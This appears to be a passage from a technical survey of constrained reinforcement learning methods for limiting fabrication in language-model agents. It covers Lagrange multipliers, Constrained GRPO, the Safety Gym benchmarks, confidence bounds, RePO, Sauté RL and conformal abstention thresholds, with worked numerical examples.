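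CPO uses the curvature of the KL divergence, which requires a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. Stooke and colleagues also note that CPO's search for a safe step length takes time, and that simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in a later comparison on Safety Gym.

Wu and colleagues use a less demanding method that has no multiplier. They wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate, and found that poorly tuned multipliers led to oscillation or excessive caution. Their program trains only for brevity while accuracy stays close to that of the original model, and only for accuracy when it falls too far. The equivalent for fabrication would be to train only to reduce fabrication whenever its estimated rate was too high, and only on the reward otherwise. With 256 responses, the choice between the two would often depend on chance.

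### Why the order of normalization matters in GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation interferes with the multipliers if the program combines reward and costs first. The combined score of response *i* is:

Sᵢ = λ_R Rᵢ − λ₁ C₁ᵢ − … − λ_K C_Kᵢ

Summing first gives the response this advantage, the number that determines how strongly training favors it:

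Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / std(S)

The alternative is to normalize each signal separately and then combine them:

Aᵢ = λ_R (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R) − Σ λₖ (Cₖᵢ − mean(Cₖ)) / std(Cₖ)

The first formula divides every signal by std(S), which depends on every multiplier. The effective weight of each normalized signal is therefore its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by std(S).

Suppose four of a group's eight responses succeed, and one of those four fabricates. Two others, one successful and one not, use the wrong format, which is penalized separately. Raising the fabrication multiplier from 1 to 4 while the reward and format multipliers stay at 1 exactly doubles this group's std(S), from 0.60 to 1.20.

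| Order | Fabrication multiplier | Effective weight on reward | Effective weight on fabrication | Effective weight on format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum first | 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Sum first | 4 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| Normalize first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalize first | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

When the program sums first, quadrupling the fabrication multiplier only doubles the weight on fabrication and halves the other two weights. The format limit gets weaker even though nobody changed its multiplier. When the program normalizes first, only the fabrication weight changes. (With softmax-normalized multipliers the weights would still compete, since they sum to 1, but the division would add no further interference.)

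The formula also shows that summing first can cancel a multiplier completely. Suppose the program has cut the reward's weight to 0.01 to concentrate on a violated limit. In a group where no response has a cost, S is 0.01 times the reward. Dividing by its standard deviation removes the 0.01, so the reward affects training at full strength. Similarly, in a group where every response succeeds, only the costs vary, so they affect training at full strength even if their multiplier is tiny.

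Normalizing first also has a disadvantage, because it makes rare events count for more. In the group of eight, equal multipliers make a fabrication weigh about 1.5 times as much as a success. If one response in 16 fabricated and half succeeded, a fabrication would weigh about twice as much. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Its multiplier therefore no longer measures how many points of task success offset one point of fabrication. The limit keeps its meaning because the program still compares it with the raw fabrication rate.

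### Results of Constrained GRPO

The first test was a small grid on which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Summing before normalizing pushed both violation rates almost to zero early in training, although the learned multipliers were small. Normalizing first let the rates rise toward their limits, and results varied less across five training runs. Each update used only 64 episodes. If the program counts at most one violation of each kind per episode, an agent at the 1% limit for one kind would have no violations of that kind in about half of its batches.

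The second test used NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. Girgis and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, trained it on driving examples, and then applied reinforcement learning on about 11,000 more scenes. The main reward was for progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required the car to stay in the drivable area, avoid collisions that were its own fault and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The table gives scores on real scenes, with 1 being the best.

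| Training | Drivable area | No at-fault collisions | Correct direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Any violation sets the reward to zero | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Multipliers, sum first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.987 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
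| Multipliers, normalize first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Normalizing first gave the best overall score, but the car still left the drivable area in 7.2% of cases, down from 21.1% but seven times the 1% limit. Progress along the road also fell below its starting level, so part of the improvement in safety was a tradeoff against progress.

With summing first, the program raised the drivable-area weight almost to its maximum and cut the reward's weight almost to zero. Progress still rose for much of training, and the car kept leaving the drivable area too often. The cancellation described above would explain this, because the reward would have had its full effect in any group where all 16 attempts had the same violations.

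Setting the reward to zero after any violation did worse than either version with multipliers and left the overall score below where it started. If every attempt in a group breaks some rule, they all score zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. An attempt that fixes one violation but not another also earns no credit. Strict conditions don't always fail, though, and the medical agent that Chen, Zhang and Cai trained under one could still learn from attempts that failed it because its reward had other terms.

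A multiplier method built on PPO, an older algorithm that does train a critic, had fewer collisions than Constrained GRPO on real scenes but scored lower overall, at 0.737. On harder synthetic scenes, it scored slightly higher, 0.536 to 0.516.

The third test trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward favored short responses, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. Girgis and colleagues set a different correctness target for each model size, because a target beyond a model's ability would have made the optimization problem infeasible. The table lists those targets as limits on wrong answers, alongside the results on test problems.

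| Model size | Limit on wrong answers | Sum first | Normalize first | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 36.0% | 28.8% | 39.6% |
| 3 billion | 10% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 35.8% |
| 7 billion | 5% | 26.9% | 11.3% | 10.9% |

Normalizing first produced fewer wrong answers than summing first at every model size. The models met all their limits on the training problems, but none met the limit on wrong answers on the test problems. The two larger models trained with normalizing first gave about twice as many wrong answers on the test problems as the limit allowed. The multiplier could not have corrected this, because the program updated it using only the training problems.

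## Do constrained learners stay within their limits?

Constrained methods usually bring the constrained quantity much closer to its limit than ordinary training does, but they often fail to keep it within that limit. In benchmarks with simulated robots, the standard algorithms finish above the limit on a large share of tasks. Every violation during training matters for a robot that learns in the real world. But a language model normally trains in a sandbox, where its fabrications mislead nobody, so the fabrication rate that matters is that of the checkpoint (saved version of the model) the developer releases.

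### Why the rate swings around the limit

The multiplier rises only after the measured rate has exceeded the limit, and it keeps rising until the rate comes back down. By then the multiplier is too high, so training pushes the rate well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the rate exceeds the limit again.

In a simplified example of the cycle, suppose the limit is 2% and the correct multiplier is 4. The multiplier rises by 1 for each percentage point the fabrication rate is above the limit, and falls by 1 for each point below. The rate at the next checkpoint falls by one point for each unit the multiplier is above 4, and rises by one point for each unit below.

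| Checkpoint | Fabrication rate | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 3.5 |

At checkpoint 3 the rate is already below the limit, but the multiplier is still above 4, so the rate drops further. Checkpoint 7 is the same as checkpoint 1, and the cycle repeats as long as training continues.

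*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this instability is widely recognized, even in methods with a single multiplier, and adds instantaneous feedback to compensate for the multiplier's delay. PID control has the same purpose. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes both PID control and the ordinary update with a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances. It reports less oscillation, though only in simulated environments.

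### What an average conceals

The six checkpoints have an average fabrication rate of exactly 2%, but three of them exceed the limit. A guarantee about the average would hold here, but a developer who stopped at checkpoint 1 would release a model that fabricates on 3% of prompts. To benefit from the guarantee, the developer would have to keep all six models and choose one at random for each prompt.

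Two formulas separate the cases. For K checkpoints with policies π₁ to π_K:

- average excess = (1/K) Σ (C(πₖ) − d)
- average violation = (1/K) Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

The average excess over the limit is zero here because safe checkpoints cancel unsafe ones. The average violation counts safe checkpoints as zero, so it stays at a third of a percentage point however long training lasts. Theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the total of its shortfalls over training. A regret bound that allows cancellation can hold even if the fabrication rate keeps swinging above and below its limit. A bound that doesn't allow cancellation requires the average violation to become small.

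Convergence of the last policy is a stronger property, because if later checkpoints converge to a policy within the limit, the average violation must also shrink to zero. This kind of convergence is the goal of both the optimistic method of Li and colleagues and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, the source of the earlier two-state example.

Shrinking the multiplier a little at every update can make the swings die out. If each update in the example first removed a tenth of the multiplier, the swings would shrink by about 5% per checkpoint. However, the rate would settle at 2.4%, because a multiplier of 4 would lose 0.4 at each update, and the rate would have to stay 0.4 points above the 2% limit to replace that loss. Removing a smaller fraction would bring the rate closer to 2% but make the swings last longer.

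Convergence proofs also need assumptions that a language model does not meet. Liu and colleagues, for example, prove convergence for finitely many states and actions, and they assume the policy can set its probabilities separately in every state. A language model cannot do this. The theory therefore shows that endless oscillation is avoidable in principle, but we cannot use it to predict how far a particular checkpoint will be from its limit.

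### What the robot benchmarks found

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and used it to compare constrained algorithms. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards, with a new random layout in every episode. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the limit allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5%.

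The table gives results at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments and three training runs in each. TRPO is an older algorithm similar to PPO. Reward and violation are both relative to PPO without constraints. Violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. A run within the limit counts as zero, so safe runs cannot offset unsafe ones.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation |
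|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

CPO, which tries to keep every update within the limit, removed only about 40% of the excess. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, and infer that their environments are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) tested CPO on Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, where it needed about 1.5 million training steps to get within the limit.

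The multiplier methods nearly eliminated violations but lost most of the reward. The loss was most extreme for the four-legged robot, which learned to walk and complete tasks when trained without constraints. With a multiplier, it stayed close to the limit by doing almost nothing, earning none of the unconstrained reward under PPO and about 5% under TRPO.

Later suites found more violations by multiplier methods. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended Safety Gym with new robots and tasks and tested 16 algorithms. In the navigation tasks, layouts are random and robots must avoid hazards. In the velocity tasks, a robot moves forward under a speed limit. Counting the tasks on which each algorithm's final cost was over the limit gives:

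| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over the limit, of 20 | Velocity tasks over the limit, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 6 | 1 |
| PPO with PID control | 11 | 0 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 12 | 2 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |
| RCPO | 13 | 0 |

Here too, the average cost can be within the limit while the cost on individual tasks exceeds it. PPO with a multiplier has an average cost of 84% of the limit across the 20 navigation tasks, but it exceeds the limit on six of them. TRPO with a multiplier averages 98% of the limit across the velocity tasks, but its cost with the humanoid robot is 238% of the limit.

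Ji and colleagues found that multiplier methods spent more of their training than CPO did both far above and far below the limit. PID control reduced the time far above it but did not ensure that the final policy complied. The PID version of PPO finished over the limit on almost twice as many navigation tasks as the plain version.

Whether an agent stays within its limit also depends on the code. In one task, where a simple robot has to reach a series of goals, PPO with a multiplier finished at 150% of the limit in one software library and at 77% in another, where it also earned more reward. Two developers who report using the same algorithm and limit may therefore find that one agent exceeds the limit and the other doesn't.

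OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of results from another software library, shows a similar pattern with a limit of 25. After 10 million training steps, CPO was within the limit on all six velocity tasks but exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks. PPO with a multiplier exceeded it on five of the eight navigation tasks. On one of the other three, its average cost was 21.7, but the standard deviation was 32, larger than the limit.

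Other results are better. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), PPO with a multiplier settled at the cost threshold in both of the Safety Gym tasks tested. In the OmniSafe results, two algorithms that train on episodes with early termination stayed within the limit on all eight navigation tasks. In several cases their cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, as expected if the program ended each episode once its cost reached 25. Early termination works for collisions, which a simulator can count as they happen, but it would not hold a fabrication rate at 2% of prompts, because an agent stopped after its first fabrication has already fabricated on that prompt.

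These robots used small networks trained from scratch, and a single episode could contain many unsafe steps. Fabrication is rarer, and at most one is counted per prompt. The benchmarks therefore do not show how often a language model will exceed its limit, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model trained with a limit will stay within it.

### When the limit is out of reach

If no policy can meet the limit, as in the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 3% of all responses, the multiplier never stops rising. With a limit of 2% and a multiplier learning rate of 10, it rises by about 0.1 at every step, even if the agent never fabricates, and reaches 100 after about 1,000 steps. A false alarm then counts as much as 100 task successes, so the updates mostly respond to the judge's errors and the agent stops learning its task. Roy and colleagues saw this happen when they forbade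 a game character from touching the ground.

A limit that is barely attainable causes similar trouble. With a 2% limit, if the most honest agent available fabricates on 1.9% of prompts and gives up 0.5 of reward, the bound that Liu and colleagues use allows a correct multiplier as high as 500. If that agent fabricates on exactly 2% of prompts, the multiplier has no upper bound.

A model may start out above a limit it can eventually meet, and a low limit makes recovery slow. With a learning rate of 10 and a limit of 2%, the multiplier can rise by as much as 9.8 in one step, if every response fabricates, but can fall by at most 0.2. Suppose a model starts out fabricating on 7% of prompts and stays there for 200 steps. The multiplier climbs by 0.5 a step, from 0 to 100. If fabrication then stopped completely, the multiplier would still take 480 steps to return to 4, and training would strongly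 favor declining anything doubtful during that time.

If the multiplier keeps climbing while the fabrication rate stays flat, the limit is probably unattainable for that model and judge. A developer then has to relax the limit, fix the judge or give the model a better way to succeed honestly.

### Starting below the limit and leaving a margin

Starting capability training from a model that already meets the limit avoids the early build-up. The developer might first teach the model to decline when a tool is missing, and add the task reward only once the fabrication rate is below 2%. The starting model is also a fallback if no later checkpoint meets the limit.

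But a model that starts below the 2% limit can still exceed it later. While the fabrication rate is below the limit, the multiplier drifts toward zero, and task training can then raise fabrication before the multiplier responds. A short trial run could provide a better starting value than zero, though the multiplier would still drift downward until fabrication increased. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. A model that almost never fabricates gives such an algorithm very few examples.

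Another precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the one that applies at release. In the six-checkpoint example, training at 1% would make the fabrication rate swing between 0% and 2% instead of between 1% and 3%, so every checkpoint would meet the 2% limit. But in the earlier example of the agent with broken documents, lowering the limit from 2% to 1% reduces task success from 54% to 50%. If the rate swings less during training, the training limit can be closer to the release limit, and the agent loses less capability.

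### How many prompts a claim needs

Whatever happened during training, the developer can test the chosen checkpoint on held-out prompts, which played no part in training. If a model fabricates on each prompt independently with probability *p*, the chance that it never fabricates in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

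*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent fabricates on none of 300 test prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its fabrication rate is 0.99%. A perfect score therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%, not that it is zero. For *n* prompts with no fabrications, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

The table shows how many prompts a developer needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%.

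| Fabrications found | Prompts needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% |
| 1 | 236 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 313 | 0.6% |
| 10 | about 845 | 1.2% |

The observed rate has to be well below 2% in every row, so a model exactly at its limit will almost always fail. A small test also rejects many models that are below the limit. A model with a true rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 149 prompts with no fabrications allowed. Its chance rises to about 77% with 845 prompts and up to 10 fabrications allowed.

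These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts give less information than one response to each of 300. The developer also has to choose the checkpoint before the test. Suppose six checkpoints all fabricate on exactly 2% of prompts, and the developer tests each on its own 149 prompts. The chance that at least one passes is about 26%, not 5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each checkpoint would have to answer 237 prompts without fabricating.

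### Building the test into the method

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine a stricter training limit with a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which maximizes a learned helpfulness score while limiting the average of a learned harmfulness score. It works as follows:

1. The program sets aside some of the prompts for the final test.
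2. It trains a model on the rest with a multiplier, under the condition that average cost + K × standard deviation of cost stays within the limit. K is larger when the batches or the test set are small.
3. It runs the trained model on the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

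With the risk set at 10%, the whole procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model over the limit. The basic proof assumes that the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version for bounded costs that does not need this assumption.

They ran the procedure 30 times with a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, and a risk setting of 10%. Every model passed the final test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. By the formula above, no failures in 30 independent trials would support a failure rate below about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. However, the trials were not fully independent because their training data was resampled. And because every model passed, the experiment did not show whether the final test would reject a bad model.

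In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B under five increasingly strict limits. HC-RLHF met all five and ordinary Safe RLHF met the three loosest, but each result comes from a single model. HC-RLHF's extra caution did not obviously make its responses less helpful. GPT-4 rated them more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 unseen prompts, with 15 ties.

These limits apply to an average score, so a very harmless response can offset a harmful one. Scoring each fabrication 1 and every other response 0 would make the same procedure limit the fabrication rate directly, but the training margin would need retuning. With 256 responses per batch, 4,000 test prompts and the paper's settings for K, a 2% limit would require training to hold the fabrication rate to about 0.24%. Batches would then average less than one fabrication, too few to adjust the multiplier reliably. The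 final test is much less strict, and a model with a true rate of about 1.5% would pass it roughly nine times in ten.

### When the prompts change

A held-out test can reveal that a model learned to behave well only on its training prompts. This matters for language models because training often reuses a fixed set of prompts. It did in the mathematics experiment by Girgis and colleagues, where the models met their limits in training but missed one of those limits on test problems. This is less of a problem in Safety Gym because every episode has a new layout, but those layouts all come from the same distribution.

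A model that stays within its limit on one mix of prompts may exceed it on another. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use, and warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common later. Fabrication rates can shift for the same reason. Suppose a model fabricates on 1% of ordinary prompts and on 11% of prompts where a needed tool is missing. If a tenth of the test prompts lack a tool, the overall rate is 2%. If an outage doubles that share, the rate rises to 3%, although the model has not changed. Testing more prompts from the original mix would not reveal this increase. Reporting the two rates separately would at least let users calculate the overall rate for their own mix.

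## Does the limit cover the average, each prompt or every action?

Even if the mix of prompts never changes, a 2% limit restricts only the average fabrication rate across prompts. An agent can meet it by fabricating in 2% of its attempts at every prompt, or by always fabricating on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. In the second case, a user whose questions all come from that 2% would get a fabrication every time. The constraint is therefore not "hard" in the everyday sense of a rule that no response may break.

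It also matters whether the limit applies to prompts or to actions. If an agent takes 20 actions per prompt, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a fabrication, the agent will fabricate at least once on 33% of prompts. To fabricate on only 2% of prompts, it would need a rate of 0.1% per action.

### When safe responses offset unsafe ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". They studied harmful content, using a learned model that scores safe responses below zero and harmful ones above zero. The usual limit keeps the average score at or below zero. In their example, one response scores −10 and another +5, which average −2.5, so the model being trained meets the limit despite the harmful response.

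Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts every harm score below zero as zero before averaging, so a very safe response can't offset a harmful one. In each batch, RePO trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone, and on the harmful ones for helpfulness minus a weighted harm score. The weight rises, up to a cap, as long as any response is harmful, and it never falls. Peng and colleagues stress that this weight is not a Lagrange multiplier. The usual duality theory needs a policy strictly inside the limit, and no policy can have a rectified harm score below zero.

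The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF, which limits the average. GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost (limit 0) | Harmful, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
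| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF was well within its average limit even though nearly a quarter of its responses were harmful. RePO cut that share to 8.5%, short of its target of zero, without making the model less helpful.

If a fabrication scores 1 and anything else scores 0, no score is negative, so rectifying the scores changes nothing. RePO would then amount to a limit of zero with a penalty that only rises. Under a 2% limit on the average, low rates on some prompts could still offset high rates on others. The direct remedy is to require a rate of at most 2% on each prompt separately, but that would be hard to measure during training, because a single fabrication in 16 responses to a prompt already puts the estimate at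 about 6%.

A limit on each prompt can also greatly reduce capability. In the earlier broken-document example, the average limit let the agent answer from one in five of the broken documents. The agent can't tell which answers will contain fabrications, so a 2% limit on each prompt would let it answer from each broken document only 2% of the time. Even ignoring its ten fabrications elsewhere, its success rate would fall from 54% to 50.4%, barely better than always declining. Pandit and colleagues limit the average because enforcing safety on every sample would mean optimizing against the worst possible response, which they consider brittle.

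### Probability, tail and almost-sure limits

There are intermediate forms between a limit on the average and a limit on every case. Let Z be the total cost of one episode, such as the number of invented citations in a research report:

- An average limit requires the mean of Z to be at most d.
- A probability limit, or chance constraint, requires Z to exceed some level b in at most a share ε of episodes.
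- A tail limit requires the mean of Z over the worst share ε of episodes to be at most d. This mean is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that finance also uses.
- An almost-sure limit requires Z to stay at or below b with probability 1.

Suppose two agents write 1,000 reports each, and each agent invents 80 citations. The first agent puts 13 in each of five reports and one in each of 15 others. The second puts one in each of 80 reports.

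| Inventions | Average per report | Reports with any | CVaR, worst 1% of reports | Most in one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 0.08 | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Scattered | 0.08 | 8% | 1 | 1 |

An average limit can't distinguish these agents. The clustered agent passes a rule that at most 5% of reports may contain an invention, while the scattered one fails it. The results reverse under a rule that the worst 1% of reports may average at most two inventions.

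When the cost only records whether an episode contains a fabrication, a limit on the average cost is the same as a limit on the probability of fabrication. The CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, equals the fabrication rate divided by ε, up to a maximum of 1. With a 2% rate, the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of 0.4. A tail limit therefore adds a further constraint only if some fabrications cost more than others, or if it applies to the rates of individual prompts. For an agent with a 2% overall rate, the rate on the worst 2% of prompts is 100% if all its fabrications occur there, and 2% if it fabricates equally often on every prompt.

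The tail of the cost distribution is also hard to estimate, because the worst 1% of a batch of 256 responses is only two or three responses. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR fail when violations are rare. They instead use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost using its mean and variance. This bound can give a warning before any episode crosses the limit. For a yes-or-no cost, however, the bound equals the fabrication rate, so it gives no early warning. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to find bad outputs more often, which gives the model more rare failures to learn from.

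Most work that applies CVaR to language models optimizes it without setting a limit on it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes maximizing the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes minimizing the CVaR of constraint violations, but its only experiment is a proof of concept in a simple text-based navigation task.

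### A budget the agent can see

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for the almost-sure form. They give the agent a budget for each episode and add the remaining budget to its state:

remaining budget after a step = remaining budget before it − cost of the step

Once the budget is below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the ordinary task score at every step. This removes the separate constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the problem. As the penalty grows toward infinity, the best achievable score approaches the best score achievable when every episode must stay within budget. In practice the penalty is finite, so the guarantee is approximate.

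The agent needs to see the budget because the right action can depend on how much is left. When Sootla and colleagues hid the budget on a double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, the agent left much of the budget unused and performed worse.

The Sauté experiments used five training runs per method and usually 100 episodes per trained policy. On a simpler pendulum task, every Sauté episode stayed within budget, while multiplier methods and CPO each exceeded it in some episodes. On the double pendulum, agents with an average limit favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others, the same kind of compensation that Peng and colleagues found in language models. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes still went over budget, and average task performance was lower than with the multiplier method because the agent sacrificed the task in a few episodes.

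The method has other drawbacks. Every limit adds a variable to the state, which can increase the amount of training data needed, and Sootla and colleagues did not test several limits at once. Agents can still break the limit during training. The penalty also needs tuning. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at 10,000, probably for numerical reasons.

A visible budget helps less with fabrication. If the agent may never fabricate, its remaining budget is zero until it breaks the limit, so seeing the budget gives it no useful information and only the large penalty discourages fabrication. If it may fabricate a few times, a judge has to count fabrications while the agent works. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues has the same difficulty.

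A stricter approach puts a limit on every state. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected cost averages danger over the whole trajectory, whereas a car must keep a safe distance at every moment. Their method limits the worst violation still to come and learns a separate multiplier for each state. In some states a violation is unavoidable, such as when a fast car is already too close to an obstacle, and the multiplier there would rise forever unless capped. A language-model agent can usually still avoid fabrication by saying that it cannot do the task.

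### What software can enforce without training

Some rules about individual actions can be enforced without training. Before running a tool call, a program can check whether the tool's name is on a list and refuse the call if it isn't. Restricted decoding works earlier, while the model is writing, by setting the probability of any token that would break a required format to zero, so the model can only write a tool name from the list.

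Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, combined three safeguards against invented tool names in an assistant for financial advisors. The system prompt lists every valid tool. A name check responds to an unknown name by returning an error message that lists the valid ones, so that the model can correct itself. About 5% of the worked training examples show a model recovering from such an error. Liu then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward that gave no correctness credit to any attempt that used an invented tool name. Invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1% on held-out queries.

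Liu did not test the layers separately. The model with the 8% rate had already trained on the recovery examples, so the GRPO reward may explain much of the drop. The name check is the only layer that works regardless of what the model has learned, because it blocks every call to an unlisted tool. But only 9% of the 200 failures Liu examined after training involved an invented tool name, while 39% involved a wrong parameter value.

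Restricted decoding can replace a call to an unlisted tool with an unsuitable call to a listed one. If the only listed tool recalibrates a vehicle's sensors, a model that must write a listed name may call that tool for a request about routes. The list therefore needs an option for calling no tool. Neither method can determine whether a reported result is true. Mohandas (2026) points out in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* that restricted decoding guarantees a correct format but does not address factual validity.

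### Thresholds set after training

A threshold can limit false answers without changing the model. A program scores each answer for reliability, for instance by how well repeated samples agree, and withholds answers that score too low. Conformal methods choose the threshold from calibration questions with known answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this procedure:

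1. Start with a very strict threshold and find the calibration answers that pass it.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on their error rate.
3. If the bound is within the limit, loosen the threshold and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the loosest threshold that passed.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that nothing distinguishes the calibration questions from those that follow. It also concerns an average over questions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a related conformal guarantee for factual claims gives no certainty about each answer and holds relative to a reference judgment. A conformal threshold can therefore have the same bad 2% of prompts as constrained training, and its judge's errors carry over to it.

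Kotte also derives a minimum price in coverage. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and may be wrong in at most a share α of its answers, it must decline at least:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong 10% of the time must decline at least 8.2% of questions to lower the error rate among those it answers to 2%. That minimum assumes that it declines only questions it would get wrong. A real score for choosing which questions to decline will also reject some correct answers, so the model will have to decline more. In Kotte's tests, a 72-billion-parameter model was wrong 24% of the time when finding names in news text and would have had to decline at least 15.6% of inputs to lower its error rate to 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model that was wrong 42% of the time would have had to decline at least 35.6%.

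Certifying a threshold also requires a lot of calibration data. With a 2% limit and a 10% risk of wrongly approving a threshold, the simplest bound Kotte tests needs about 3,750 accepted answers with no errors, and a sharper bound needs about 350. At strict targets, the best of three methods could certify a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

Kotte moved thresholds to new datasets on which the model's error rate was above the target, and 14 of 16 missed the target. Adjusting the threshold during use did not fix this, although it helped when conditions changed gradually. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies such adjustments when an adversary may choose the questions. It states that strict control is generally impossible, and aims only to make the total excess grow more slowly than the number of questions.

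Mohandas sets a limit for each prompt instead. The method samples many responses to one prompt, and a verifier marks each as valid or invalid. If the samples establish that the model's failure rate on that prompt is within the limit, the user gets the next response. Otherwise the system declines to answer. A low failure rate on one prompt therefore can't offset a high rate on another, but at a 2% limit the stated bound requires about 7,900 samples per prompt with no failures. A verifier reliable enough for this test could also reject invalid responses individually.

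Mohandas tested a much looser limit of 40% and reports that the method approved every easy question after 9.3 samples on average. But the paper's formula requires at least 17 samples for approval, even if none fails, so the experiment can't have followed the stated rule.

### Resetting the threshold after each round

A developer can train for capability alone and set a new threshold after each round. If training improves the model's knowledge, more answers will pass at the same error rate, as in the earlier abstention example. If training makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, fewer may pass. The limit can hold in both cases because coverage changes instead of the error rate.

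Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested this approach on factual questions without access to sources. They trained three models with GRPO, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including declining to answer. After training, they withheld answers that fell below a reliability threshold. They applied the same kind of threshold to the untrained models and compared error rates when both versions answered the same share of questions. Accuracy training lowered the error rate among answers in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 percentage points on average.

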